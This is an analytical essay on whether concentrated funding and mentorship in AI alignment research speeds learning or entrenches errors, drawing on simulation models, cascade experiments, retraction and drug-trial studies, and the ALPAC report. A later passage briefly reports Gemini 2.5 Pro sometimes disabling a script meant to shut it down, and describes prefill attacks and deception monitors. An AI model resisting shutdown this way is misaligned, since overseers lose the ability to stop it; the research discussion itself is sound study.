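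Each researcher in Zollman's model chooses between two methods, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 50.1% of the time. In every round, each researcher runs 1,000 trials of the method they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the people they are connected to. Nobody tests the method they think is worse, so if unlucky results convince everyone that the better method is worse, it produces no more data. The same thing happens when an approach loses its only funder.

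Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw everyone's results with rings in which each person saw only two neighbors' results. The rings were slower to agree but more often settled on the better method. An unlucky run of results affected only part of a ring, so a few people kept using the better method long enough for its advantage to become clear.

He also tried a wheel, a ring with one extra person in the center who is connected to everyone. It did worse than the ring but better than the group in which everyone shared everything. The researchers in this model share data, not verdicts, so the result is weak evidence about people who copy a leader's conclusion.

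Zollman concluded that groups benefit from transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test each option but eventually ends. Either sparse communication or stubborn researchers could provide it, but combining the two made disagreement last too long.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with other settings and found that sparse communication helped only when groups were small, researchers collected little data at a time, and the two methods were almost equally good. In groups of six, the ring's advantage fell to about two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and vanished when it worked 53% of the time.

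The ring also made larger groups only slightly more accurate and much slower. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the ring found the better method every time, compared with 99.12% of the time for the fully connected group. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, and the fully connected group took 20.

Many alignment approaches seem to fall inside that narrow range, because they have few researchers, noisy results and rivals that are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues would still not advise restricting communication, since nobody can know in advance how different two approaches are, and a small change to the model can reverse the result. They recommend gathering more data or having researchers test options they don't currently favor. A funder could do this by paying a few people to keep working on an approach that most experts have rejected.

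Transient diversity remained valuable across their simulations. But in a differently built model, AnneMarie Borg found that diversity accompanied success only under specific conditions. *Better than Best* describes another way to preserve diversity. In its simulations, groups whose members adopted any option better than their own could outperform groups whose members always chose the best one they knew of. If that applies to research, a field might learn more when newcomers follow several good mentors than when they all follow the best one.

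### The disputed story of peptic ulcers

Zollman's historical example was peptic ulcers. In the usual account, doctors in the first half of the 20th century seriously considered two causes, excess acid and bacteria. Then in 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, and research on bacteria stopped for decades. His staining method was unsuitable for detecting them. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was the main cause, which later won them a Nobel Prize.

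If this account were correct, the case would closely match the fear that in alignment research, one respected person will publish a negative result and almost everyone will abandon a correct idea. Zollman thought Palmer's study had been too influential.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the text of 162 English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of ulcers to see what researchers had been writing before Palmer. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The letters "acid" appeared in 145. Palmer could hardly have ended research on a bacterial cause, because it had almost stopped already.

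The theory that bacteria cause ulcers may have declined for other reasons. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not replicate their results. Cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion seemed to cure patients. Many doctors also thought that stress caused ulcers, especially after cases rose sharply among soldiers in the Second World War.

The search covered only English-language papers in one database, and it could have missed some of those because software had labelled many of them by topic. The researchers who first turned away from bacteria did so without Palmer's influence, but Palmer may have prolonged the error by discouraging people from returning to bacteria.

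Radomski and colleagues also doubt that a similar case would be easy to find. A well-known result reaches more potential critics, so it usually leads to controversy rather than a general retreat. The debate over SAEs partly fits this pattern, because Marks and Garriga-Alonso, who work in the field, publicly replied to the negative verdict. Zollman's model still describes a possible outcome, but without the ulcer case it lacks its best evidence that this outcome has occurred.

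### How often people copy in the laboratory

In 1997, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published one of the best-known experimental tests of cascades, a small game in which participants guessed which of two urns was in use. Each in turn privately saw a ball that pointed to the correct urn two times out of three, then announced a guess to the others. If the first two people guess the same urn and the third sees a ball pointing to the other one, the odds are 2 to 1 that the third person's ball is misleading. That person should therefore copy the others, which starts a cascade.

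Anderson and Holt reported strong support for the theory of informational cascades. But Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran their own experiment to test whether people copied others because they had reasoned correctly about probabilities, and found little sign that they had. The rule "follow your own signal" explained the choices much better than correct reasoning did.

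The two ways of thinking lead to different guesses only when other people's choices contradict a person's own evidence. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments to study such cases. When the data showed that copying would have paid better, participants failed to copy most of the time. On average, they went against their own evidence only if the odds that it was wrong were greater than 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 should have been enough. In an earlier version of the study, Weizsäcker reported that participants in these situations earned only slightly more than they would have by choosing at random.

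Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (*Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, 2012) agreed that people copy too little but thought that Weizsäcker had overstated the problem. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of participants' private evidence from the results, which added random error, even though the experimenters had told participants the true values. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used those values and a slightly different set of 13 experiments, with 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people.

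| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How often people copied when copying paid better | 44% | 60% |
| Odds against their own evidence at which half of them copied | about 2 to 1 | about 1.6 to 1 |

In the corrected figures, when people should have copied, they earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned them. Guessing would have been right half the time, so this result is less impressive than it looks. People followed their own evidence in 92% of the cases where it was the better guide.

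These thresholds show how the research lead's followers might behave if they were like the participants. When a follower's own test favors the approach, the odds are 1.56 to 1 that the test is misleading. Half of such followers would stay with the approach according to the corrected figures, and more than half according to Weizsäcker's. Those who stayed would be wrong more often than right, but their choices would reveal some of their evidence to others, so the lead's verdict would spread more slowly than the theory predicts.

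Other experiments are less reassuring. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues mention one with almost 20,000 observations in which the tendency to rely too much on one's own evidence nearly vanished. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory (2018)*, participants who received better evidence than the people they were watching made the opposite error. When a handful of those people all made the same choice, the better-informed participants copied them too often. They would have done better without seeing anyone else's choice.

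A researcher with good results from an unfashionable approach could make the same mistake after seeing several less-informed colleagues leave. How much people copy others therefore seems to depend on the situation, so no single figure from these games shows how much alignment researchers do.

### When the leader also offers places and references

Participants in these games earned money only for being right, and the people they copied could not help them afterwards. A junior researcher may want a place in the lead's program, a reference or a job. The finding that people often copy too little in such games is therefore weak evidence that people who need a leader's approval will do the same. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2021) note that social psychologists have long thought conforming helps people win rewards and avoid punishment when their peers evaluate them.

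A small addition to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a junior researcher thinks, after considering everything, that the lead is wrong with probability r. Being right is worth 1, being wrong is worth 0, and agreeing with the lead brings an extra benefit b. The researcher does better by agreeing if:

(1 − r) + b > r, or b > 2r − 1

Someone who is 60% sure that the lead is wrong will still agree if the benefit of agreeing is worth more than 0.2 times the value of being right. For someone who is 80% sure, the benefit must be worth more than 0.6 times that value. Dependence on the lead should therefore suppress mild doubts first, and those doubts would often have prompted someone to run another experiment.

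Research careers also differ from the games in ways that could reduce copying. Junior researchers can read the lead's papers, argue with the lead for weeks and change projects later. Some mentors reward disagreement, which makes b smaller or negative.

People who copy others because they think the others know more can look the same from outside as people who copy to win approval, but the two groups should respond differently to new evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that information cascades are fragile, whereas conformity that people enforce with rewards or punishments gets stronger as more people join. If newcomers avoided SAEs only because they thought mentors knew more, many should start working on them after a few strong public results. If they were worried about losing places and references, most would stay away until the mentors changed their minds.

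An anonymous survey might distinguish these motives sooner. People who copied the mentor because they took the mentor's judgment as evidence should privately share that low opinion of SAEs. Those who wanted approval would rate SAEs higher in private than their choice of project suggests.

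## Evidence from other sciences

Economists have looked for the same two motives, learning from others and avoiding disapproval, in biomedical research. Alignment has only one or two well-recorded negative verdicts, but medicine has more than a thousand retracted papers, thousands of abandoned drug projects and hundreds of leading scientists who died in mid-career. Researchers can compare the topics affected by these events with similar topics that weren't. Their results are therefore harder to dismiss than a single famous case, which can mislead, as the ulcer story did.

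These studies are most useful for showing how strongly people react, how long their reactions last, and how those reactions vary with people's ties and incentives. None of the events studied closely resembles a research lead losing faith in an approach.

### Papers near a retraction

*Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) examined how withdrawing a paper from the scientific record, often because of fraud or a serious error, affects other people's work on the same topic. The study used 1,104 retracted papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It identified related papers with PubMed's similarity measure, which relies heavily on keywords assigned by professional indexers, and excluded any that shared an author with the retracted paper.

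The comparison papers were those printed immediately before and after each related paper in the same journal issue. This gave about 170,000 papers in total.

The retracted papers themselves lost 69% of their yearly citations. Related papers lost 5.7% compared with their neighbors in the journal, and the gap kept growing for years with no sign of recovery. The size of the loss depended on why the original paper had gone:

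| Why the paper was withdrawn | Change in citations to related papers |
|---|---|
| Plagiarism, double publication or other reasons that left the results standing | no clear change |
| Doubtful results, for example because nobody could replicate them | −8.7% |
| Results that nobody should build on | −6.2% |
| The same, counting only deliberate fraud | −7.8% |
| The same, counting only honest mistakes | no decline |

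Readers evidently paid attention to why a paper was retracted, since they didn't avoid a topic just because of plagiarism. Some also went back to older, sound work. Earlier papers on the topic that the retracted paper had cited gained 6.1%, while later ones that had cited the retracted paper lost 14.8%.

In fashionable topics, meaning those where an unusually large share of the papers was recent, related papers lost 14.4% of their citations, compared with 3.4% in other topics. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would surely have counted as a fashionable topic in early 2025.

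Fewer people also entered the affected topics. After retractions that left no findings to build on, the number of new papers fell by about 27% compared with similar topics. Funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, fell by about 74%.

The second figure, 74%, combines the choices of researchers and funders, so it doesn't establish that the funder greatly amplified the bad news. Azoulay and colleagues could count a grant only if it led to a paper on the topic within three years. If a scientist with an NIH grant switched topics, the old topic lost that money in the data even though nobody at NIH had made a decision. The figure also can't show whether researchers or funders moved first.

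This evidence applies only loosely to alignment. Nobody accused SAE researchers of fraud, and biomedical retractions for honest mistakes did not reduce citations to neighboring work on average. But a negative verdict covers a whole approach rather than one paper, so it could drive away more people than a retraction does, even without any scandal.

### Learning or stigma

Researchers might leave a topic after a retraction because they learned that it is less promising, or because they fear that staying would hurt their reputation. Azoulay and colleagues tried to separate these motives by comparing academics with scientists at companies. They reasoned that a company cares less about what other scientists think, as long as the work might lead to a product.

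Academics and company scientists abandoned the retracted papers to the same extent. But academics cited related papers 5.3% less, and company scientists only 0.6% less. If the retractions had revealed that the topics were poor, company scientists should have left those topics too.

Company scientists may do more applied work, which might have made it easier for them to replace one source with another. Azoulay and colleagues checked this using patents and found that academics also kept citing related papers that had contributed to a patent, so the difference between the two groups came from basic research. Finding out whether an idea works takes longest in basic research, and most alignment research is in a similar position.

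The difference between fraud and honest mistakes also suggests stigma, though less clearly, because a topic where someone had to invent results may really be less promising, and readers may suspect that other papers on it are fraudulent. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that concern for status plays an important part but that they can't measure its share with their data.

Two cases of scientific fraud show different motives for abandoning a line of research. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön faked spectacular results with organic materials at Bell Labs. Later work suggested that the effect was impossible in those materials, so researchers were right to leave. The South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang falsely reported making stem cells from a cloned human embryo in 2005. Other researchers then avoided everything connected with the work, and the South Korean government cut back its investment in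 stem cells for five years. In 2007, Harvard researchers showed that some of the group's lesser results contained useful insights into another way of making such cells. The field had wrongly rejected that part of the work for about two years.

Junior researchers may have the most to lose by defending an unpopular approach. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes a 2019 study by Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi of how a retraction affects citations to the co-authors' other work. The most eminent tenth of co-authors saw hardly any effect, while the rest lost a significant number of citations. If alignment works the same way, an established researcher could defend an unpopular approach with little risk to their reputation, but a newcomer who privately thought the approach was sound would have more reason to drop it.

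In these studies, the gap between academics and company scientists probably comes closest to measuring amplification. Both groups had the same public news, and the group that depended more on its peers' opinions reacted more. But the gap measures the effect of depending on peers in general, not of depending on a few powerful people.

### Drug firms and their competitors' failures

Drug developers have large sums at stake in their own trials. A competitor's failed drug is good news for them if it removes a rival, and bad news if it suggests that the biological idea behind both firms' drugs is wrong. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured which effect was stronger in more than 10,600 projects that entered phase II trials, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, between 1997 and 2014.

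Krieger compared projects in the two quarters after a competitor's failure with projects of the same age, for the same disease, that had no recent news of a competitor's failure. In an average quarter, firms dropped about 1.2% of their remaining projects.

| Competitor's drug that failed | Change in the rate at which firms dropped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, different biological mechanism | no clear change |
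| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, same mechanism | +109% |

Cancer drug development offers a public example of a negative verdict spreading. In 2018, Incyte announced that its drug epacodastat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing epacodastat's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had acquired in a deal worth $1.25 billion.

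The exit rate doubled, but from a low level. At the average rate, firms would drop between two and three of every 100 projects in half a year, compared with about five after the most relevant kind of failure. Most firms continued their projects, and the extra exits ended after about six months.

Each firm decided with its own money, so these figures are a rough guide to how independent decision-makers react to bad news about a shared idea. Five in 100 leave and the rest go on testing. If a comparable critique led all the researchers working on an alignment approach to abandon it within months, concentrated funding and mentoring would be a more plausible explanation.

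Krieger also found that firms were less influenced by competitors' failures when they had evidence of their own. A competitor's failure in phase II had no clear effect on projects in phase III, the larger trials that follow. Newcomers to alignment are more exposed to other people's negative results because they choose a topic before they have results of their own.

When a drug failed in a different disease, firms' reactions also depended on how many other projects shared its mechanism. If few did, firms became more than 80% more likely to drop their own project. If many did, the increase was only 7% to 16%, depending on the statistical model. Krieger suggests that firms with many such competitors could wait for more results before deciding, but in a small field, one failure may be most of the evidence that anyone expects to see for a while. After a failure in the same disease, firms reacted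 strongly regardless of how many other projects remained.

Two drugs with the same flaw could fail independently at about the same time, which would look like one firm copying another. Krieger found no rise in exits during the three quarters before a competitor's announcement, and several other checks pointed to a real reaction. The study can't show whether the firms were right to stop, since nobody finished testing the drugs they dropped. Krieger calculates that without these reactions, firms would have run phase II trials for 1,683 more quarters in total, about 3.7% more than they did. By that estimate, they moved more than $2 billion elsewhere.

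Some of the abandoned drugs may have been more valuable to other firms than to their owners. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) find that novel drug candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs. But incremental candidates are easier to evaluate, so a firm that considers only its own returns may prefer them. An alignment funder could be similarly tempted to prefer incremental work, even though it is supposed to care about what the whole field learns.

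### When a dominant scientist dies

Unlike a competitor's failure, which provides evidence about an idea, the death of a leading scientist removes only the person and leaves the evidence unchanged. Studying such deaths therefore helps show how much those scientists had been shaping other people's choices. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research.

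They divided each star's recent work into small topics, 3,076 in all, again using PubMed's measure of similarity. They compared these with 31,142 topics of equally eminent scientists who were still alive, matching on the scientist's age, the journal and year of a key paper, and how often other researchers had cited it, among other things. They left the stars' own papers out of the counts, so a fall could not simply reflect the loss of one productive author.

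| Who published | Change in papers on the star's topics | Change in NIH grants behind such papers |
|---|---|---|
| People who had written papers with the star | −21% | −23% |
| Everyone else | +9% | +12% |

The two changes roughly cancelled out within five years. The pattern also held when star scientists died suddenly, so it did not depend on them winding down their work during a long illness.

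The new contributors were mostly researchers from other topics who had published little or nothing on this one before, rather than the star's old rivals. They worked on the topic's central questions, but cited more recent research and often ignored the star's papers. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

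These outsiders could have brought in their ideas while the star was alive, yet many waited. The stars could almost never have blocked the outsiders' grants or papers directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH panel that judged grant applications, and another three edited a journal.

Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading scientist in the field. Outsiders' papers increased more after a star scientist's death if the star had been especially eminent. The increase was about 18% for stars with above-average NIH funding, compared with about 1% for the others.

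The stars' collaborators may have mattered too. Outsiders published about 14% more papers where few of the star's collaborators had recently sat on NIH panels, but their output showed no clear change where more of them had. The second estimate is imprecise. Outsiders' output also appeared to grow less in topics with tightly connected co-authors, though the difference could have been chance.

Most of these scientists depended on the NIH for funding, so on paper they had close to a single funder. Yet the NIH supported the newcomers once they entered the field. Many separate panels allocate its money, so this is another case of one funder with several judges. The effective number of funders would have looked the same before and after each death, even though outsiders were more willing to enter afterwards.

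A research lead or mentor in alignment could discourage people from an approach in the same indirect way. But the deaths show that outsiders avoid questions that a prominent person seems to dominate, and a lead may instead dislike the approach. The study did not examine approaches that the stars had publicly rejected.

The decline in collaborators' publications is easier to apply to alignment research. When a prominent researcher leaves a topic for any reason, their collaborators tend to publish less on it. This is another reason to count Nanda's co-authors separately when measuring how far the verdict on SAEs spread.

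It is less clear whether science would have been better off without the stars' dominance. In a working-paper version, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin concluded that stars tend to keep control of their fields "a bit too long". In the published article, they call the effect on society ambiguous. The outsiders did not publish more in total, since they gave up other work to enter the stars' fields. The stars had also built these fields, and keeping others out may help a young field by letting its members develop shared methods. Alignment approaches are mostly young, so this defense of gatekeeping applies to them better than to most of the topics in the study.

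### Shared authors and replication

Concentration could also affect how reliable a field's results are. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked 51,292 claims from 3,363 articles about how drugs and other chemicals affect genes, such as that a certain pollutant makes one gene less active. They compared these claims with data from LINCS L1000, a program that exposes cells to many chemicals and measures how their genes respond, using a standard method.

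Claims from a single paper matched the new measurements 19% more often than expected by chance, and claims in several papers matched them about 46% more often. Repeated publication is therefore a sign of reliability, though a weaker one than many readers would expect.

The researchers then looked at who had repeated the claims, and found that claims from what they call centralized communities were less likely to hold up. In these communities, the same authors appear on many of the papers about a claim and the papers use similar methods, whereas in decentralized communities more of the teams are independent and their methods differ.

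One would expect this result if papers with the same authors and methods also shared mistakes. The warning applies as much to favorable results about SAEs as to negative ones, some of which came from overlapping groups of authors.

The comparison between communities calls for caution because it relies on the roughly 5% of claims that had more than one published finding. A result from one type of tissue may be true even if the program's cells respond differently. Danchev and colleagues could only observe how scientists had organized themselves, so they could not rule out that centralized communities worked on harder questions.

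The study also concerns shared authors and methods, not shared funders. The number of funders doesn't show how connected researchers are, because one funder could pay for ten unconnected teams and ten funders could each pay for the same group of friends. Although 93% of the findings supported the claims, researchers cannot check a verdict on a whole approach against a database, and in alignment they rarely have anything like LINCS L1000 they could use to find out later who was right.

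### The ALPAC report

The best-known case of a few funders acting on one negative verdict comes from machine translation, an older branch of AI. During the 1950s and early 1960s, the US government funded this research, mainly on translating Russian into English. Nearly all the money came from the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency. If each agency counts as one decision-maker, the effective number of funders was at most about three.

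By 1964 these three sponsors were worried about slow progress. At the request of the NSF's director, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise them all. The sponsors could have reached separate judgements, but they shared one set of advisers. Similarly, Open Philanthropy's reviewers of MIRI later served a single funder.

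ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, with "no immediate or predictable prospect" of becoming useful. The committee recommended that the government fund better tools for human translators. It also recommended supporting computational linguistics, the scientific study of language with computers, without expecting immediate practical results.

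Few people remembered that second recommendation, which made the report more than a negative verdict. *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008), a post on the blog Earning My Turns, describes going back to the report while preparing a survey. The blogger knew the report for ending nearly all American government support for machine translation, but had forgotten its positive message about linguistics. People similarly forgot the DeepMind team's hedges about SAEs within months.

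Hutchins gives two different lengths for the collapse in American funding for machine translation after the ALPAC report. In *ALPAC* (1996), he writes that the report ended substantial funding in the United States for some twenty years. In a later history, *Machine Translation*, he writes that it ended most research funding for the next decade, followed by a revival in the 1980s. Both accounts can be true if a little money returned long before substantial funding did.

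It is harder to establish how much of this the report caused. In the later history, Hutchins writes that disillusionment came first, when the expected results failed to appear, and that it led to the report. Georgetown University's project, one of the largest, had lost its funding in 1963, before the committee existed. Funders who are already unhappy tend to ask for a review, and they might have cut their spending whatever it concluded. On this reading, the report gave the sponsors a reason for cuts that had already begun.

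But Hutchins writes that the report also made people keep quiet about their interest in machine translation for years, which budget cuts alone would not explain. Its message to the public and other scientists was that machine translation was hopeless, and an interest in it became, in Hutchins's words, "almost shameful". This closely resembles the stigma that Azoulay, Furman and colleagues suspected after retractions, although nobody in machine translation had committed fraud.

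Khlyustova, in *From the Magnetic Drum to the Babylonian Fish*, notes that the pessimism mainly affected the United States. In the 1970s, Canadian researchers built a system that began translating weather forecasts, and the European Commission bought an American system, Systran. Foreign funders could read the same report, so their decisions suggest that its evidence did not force anyone to stop. The comparison is only partial, because their needs were different. Canada had to publish in two languages every day, whereas the American government mostly wanted to read Russian science and could hire translators.

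The report also judged the output against human translation. Many users of the early systems were satisfied with a poor translation if it came quickly. A sponsor that had asked those users might have reached a milder verdict than one that asked about quality and cost. Similarly, SAEs look better to people who want new hypotheses than to people who want a classifier.

ALPAC may have been right about the rule-based approach of its time and the near future, while its readers were wrong to give up on the goal of machine translation. The systems it judged relied on hand-written rules. The methods that eventually made machine translation cheap and common learned from large collections of translated text, and they needed computers and data that nobody had in 1966. In a national case of the hot stove effect, so little American funding remained that few people in the United States were in a position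 to notice when conditions changed.

### Where the studies agree and clash

In all these cases people reacted to more than the quality of the evidence. Academics avoided papers that no one had faulted, outsiders stayed away from topics that a star dominated, and machine translation researchers hid their interest. The reactions were strongest where people or work shared a mechanism, a narrow topic or a circle of co-authors with the source. A negative verdict on SAEs should therefore affect SAE research first, and the rest of interpretability less strongly.

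The studies found that the damage lasted for different lengths of time. Drug firms returned to normal after about six months, but citations to work related to a retracted paper kept falling for years, and American machine translation took at least a decade to recover. Drug firms probably recovered sooner because they had their own trials under way, and those results would soon matter more to them than a competitor's. Academics deciding whether to enter a topic had no results of their own to correct their first impression.

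The evidence on crowding also conflicts. Retractions did the most harm in crowded, fashionable topics, whereas a drug failure in another disease did the least harm when many firms were testing the same mechanism. Academics and firms probably respond to crowding differently. An academic can move to the next fashionable topic fairly easily, while a firm in the middle of a trial has a reason to wait for the other firms' results. Alignment researchers are more like the academics, since most can change topic within months and few have an expensive trial to finish.

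Company scientists barely reacted when someone else's paper on a related topic was found to be false and retracted, yet drug firms more than doubled their exits when a closely related drug failed. Most retractions in the first study involved misconduct, which is evidence more about the researcher than about the biology, while a failed trial tests the idea directly. People with their own money at risk seem to have distinguished misconduct from evidence against the idea.

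Studies of star scientists and of replication differ on whether concentration is bad. Danchev and colleagues found that communities with shared authors produced less reliable claims, but Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin could not say whether fields would have been better off without their stars. They could both be right if dominant groups are good at starting a line of research but bad at checking it. In that case, the best time to bring in outsiders would be after the first promising results and before the first verdict.

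## Does concentration speed learning or entrench errors?

When a few people decide, a field can quickly abandon a bad approach or a good one. Few people in alignment have argued directly about which effect is larger. There is much more debate about how to choose research, which bears on how much influence any one person should have.

### Why concentration might speed learning

If most researchers give up on bad ideas too late, persuading them to stop earlier corrects a mistake. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks this is usually the case, and wrote in its December 2025 essay that many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and drops it if there are no signs of progress.

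A research lead who supervises dozens of projects also knows about failed attempts that nobody wrote up, and funders learn similar things from their grantees. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker counts private information about grantees among the organization's advantages.

The value of this early knowledge depends on how long everyone else would have waited for it. Suppose a lead's verdict moves 50 researchers off an approach three months before they would have seen the evidence themselves. A correct verdict saves 12.5 researcher-years, while a wrong one that keeps them away for three years loses 150. If a year saved counts the same as a year lost, the verdict does more good than harm only if the lead is wrong less than 8% of the time. If the evidence would have taken two years to come out, that threshold rises to 40%.

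For SAEs, the head start was closer to three months than to two years, because the main critiques were published before Nanda's first warning to applicants or within weeks after it. Unpublished failures are a better reason to listen to leads, but outsiders can't check them.

Moving people quickly to better projects matters more if skilled people are scarce. MATS turns away most of its applicants, so the field has plenty of newcomers who want to do the work, but it has far fewer people who can supervise them. The field therefore gains more when a verdict leads a senior researcher to a better project than when it leads an applicant to one.

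People also disagree about what newcomers should contribute. In an online discussion of MATS, one participant thought that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, which would make newcomers most useful for working on those ideas. Another replied that the field would benefit greatly from more people thinking about which directions are good, and that much current work suffers from a lack of such thinking. If the second participant is right, newcomers who defer to senior researchers contribute less than they could.

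A large funder can also push against a research fashion, as Open Philanthropy did in 2025 when it asked for alternatives to SAEs. A small funder might see the same problem but lack the money to redirect many researchers. However, influential people may have created the fashion. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, left out interpretability, and one of its co-authors commented on the Google DeepMind essay that the disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable. The co-author thanked Nanda for changing course publicly, since most people do it quietly, but blamed the approach's long dominance on a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah, who had helped to found the field. Many readers disagreed with the comment.

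The best-supported part of the argument for speed is that shared demands for strong baselines raise standards. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that a weak baseline had made SAE probes look better than they were. Similarly, Google DeepMind's team didn't need to examine Gemini 2.5 Pro's internals to find out why it sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

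A field can get better baselines without concentrated influence. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones without a funder asking them to, and conference reviewers can demand such comparisons too. A powerful funder or mentor may spread the practice faster, but that is a smaller benefit than creating it.

### Why it might entrench errors

The people who decide may all have learned their opinions from one another. In the December essay, Google DeepMind's team credits nine people with making its main points earlier and thanks 16 for comments on drafts. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the nine, was also among Open Philanthropy's four advisers on agent foundations in 2016. A grantmaker who asked several of these people about ambitious interpretability might mistake one shared argument for several independent findings.

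The same list also contains evidence against the worry. It includes people outside the AI companies, and some may have reached the view through their own research, which would make their agreement more convincing. At least one person who read the draft, David Bau, disagreed and published a reply called *In Defense of Curiosity*.

Newcomers who need places and grants may be unable to risk disagreeing openly. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* describes how mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS wanted to know whether these scores measure different things or mostly reflect one overall impression. If they mostly reflect one impression, a fellow who irritated a mentor by defending an unpopular approach could lose marks on all four. But none of the criteria penalizes disagreement, and a mentor might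 reward a well-argued objection.

People can also come to judge a whole approach by a test that one team chose, which is close to Marks's complaint about sparse probing. Google DeepMind's team recognizes the general danger, giving the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the team's new approach, calls this drift between a task and its purpose the main risk.

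The wrong test could reverse the ranking of two methods. One commenter on the essay discussed prefill attacks, where researchers write the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. These work well on current models, but the commenter expected more capable ones to notice and resist them. If researchers trained a model to expect such attacks and compared methods again, those that look inside the model might do better than prefill attacks, even if they do worse on today's models.

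If ten groups choose ten different tests, each test will probably have a different flaw, so an approach that fails all ten is probably weak. When a field adopts one influential team's test, results are easier to compare, but they are all affected by the same flaw.

Finally, measures that give quick answers may hinder slow research. Google DeepMind's team concedes that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration and that strict time limits might prevent them. But it adds that people can continue after two weeks if they deliberately choose to, and that some topics, such as designing new kinds of network, need longer.

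In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford defends the field's practical record. One of his examples is the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. This discovery later helped researchers design better models of another type. Such examples show that understanding a model can be useful, but not how often, and most of his examples are about making AI work better rather than safer.

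### Ngo and Shah on modest steps

Richard Ngo, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected to the December essay's whole style of reasoning. Google DeepMind's team tells researchers to start from a theory of how their work will help and to prefer work that will help within about ten years. Ngo thought this steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

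Ngo added that much of AI safety had become "marginalist", and that whole parts of the field were not trying to solve alignment. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, replied that many people really believe modest steps can greatly reduce the risk. He thinks that the vast majority of progress in the world happens that way, and that anyone who thinks modest steps can succeed should therefore generally favor them.

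Shah was not an outside judge of the essay. Its writers thank Shah for many long discussions and for being right about many of its points well before they were.

Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because it had combined two complaints. One was about work that is no longer meant to make models more aligned and mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians. The other was about solving alignment by engineering instead of science, by which Ngo meant work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognize in advance. Shah repeated the claim about progress, this time for engineering, but pointed out that "engineering" now covered much of what most people would call science.

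That broad definition makes Shah's claim easier to accept but less useful for deciding how to divide researchers between kinds of work. Suppose engineering produces 90% of all progress and employs 95% of the people. The other 5% would then produce 10% of the progress, about twice as much per person. Shah's claim is about where most progress has come from, but deciding where the next researcher should go requires knowing what one more person would add. Ngo's examples, by contrast, overstate the value of following curiosity, because people remember Newton and forget those who followed their curiosity and found nothing.

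Ngo and Shah also disagreed about whether ordinary safety work helps. Ngo said that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were roughly the only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good, and could not tell whether much of the rest was good, bad or neutral on average. Shah thought that such work substantially reduced risk overall, but that any part of the field had at least a 10% chance of making things worse.

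Ngo's two favorite fields are the ones where influential people's negative verdicts are best documented. If Shah is right, a lead who moves researchers from ambitious interpretability to measurable tasks will usually help, and later results should expose many of the mistakes. If Ngo is right, the same lead is taking researchers out of one of the few areas that reliably do good, and short-term results will not show the loss. Neither offered data that could settle this, which is a reason to have some funders and mentors who agree with Shah and some who agree with Ngo.

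### Two scoreboards

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay from May 2026, makes a narrower objection. It describes two scoreboards for interpretability research. One records whether researchers learned something real about how a model works, and the other records whether a method improved a chosen measure, such as how often a monitor catches deception. A method can do well on either and badly on the other.

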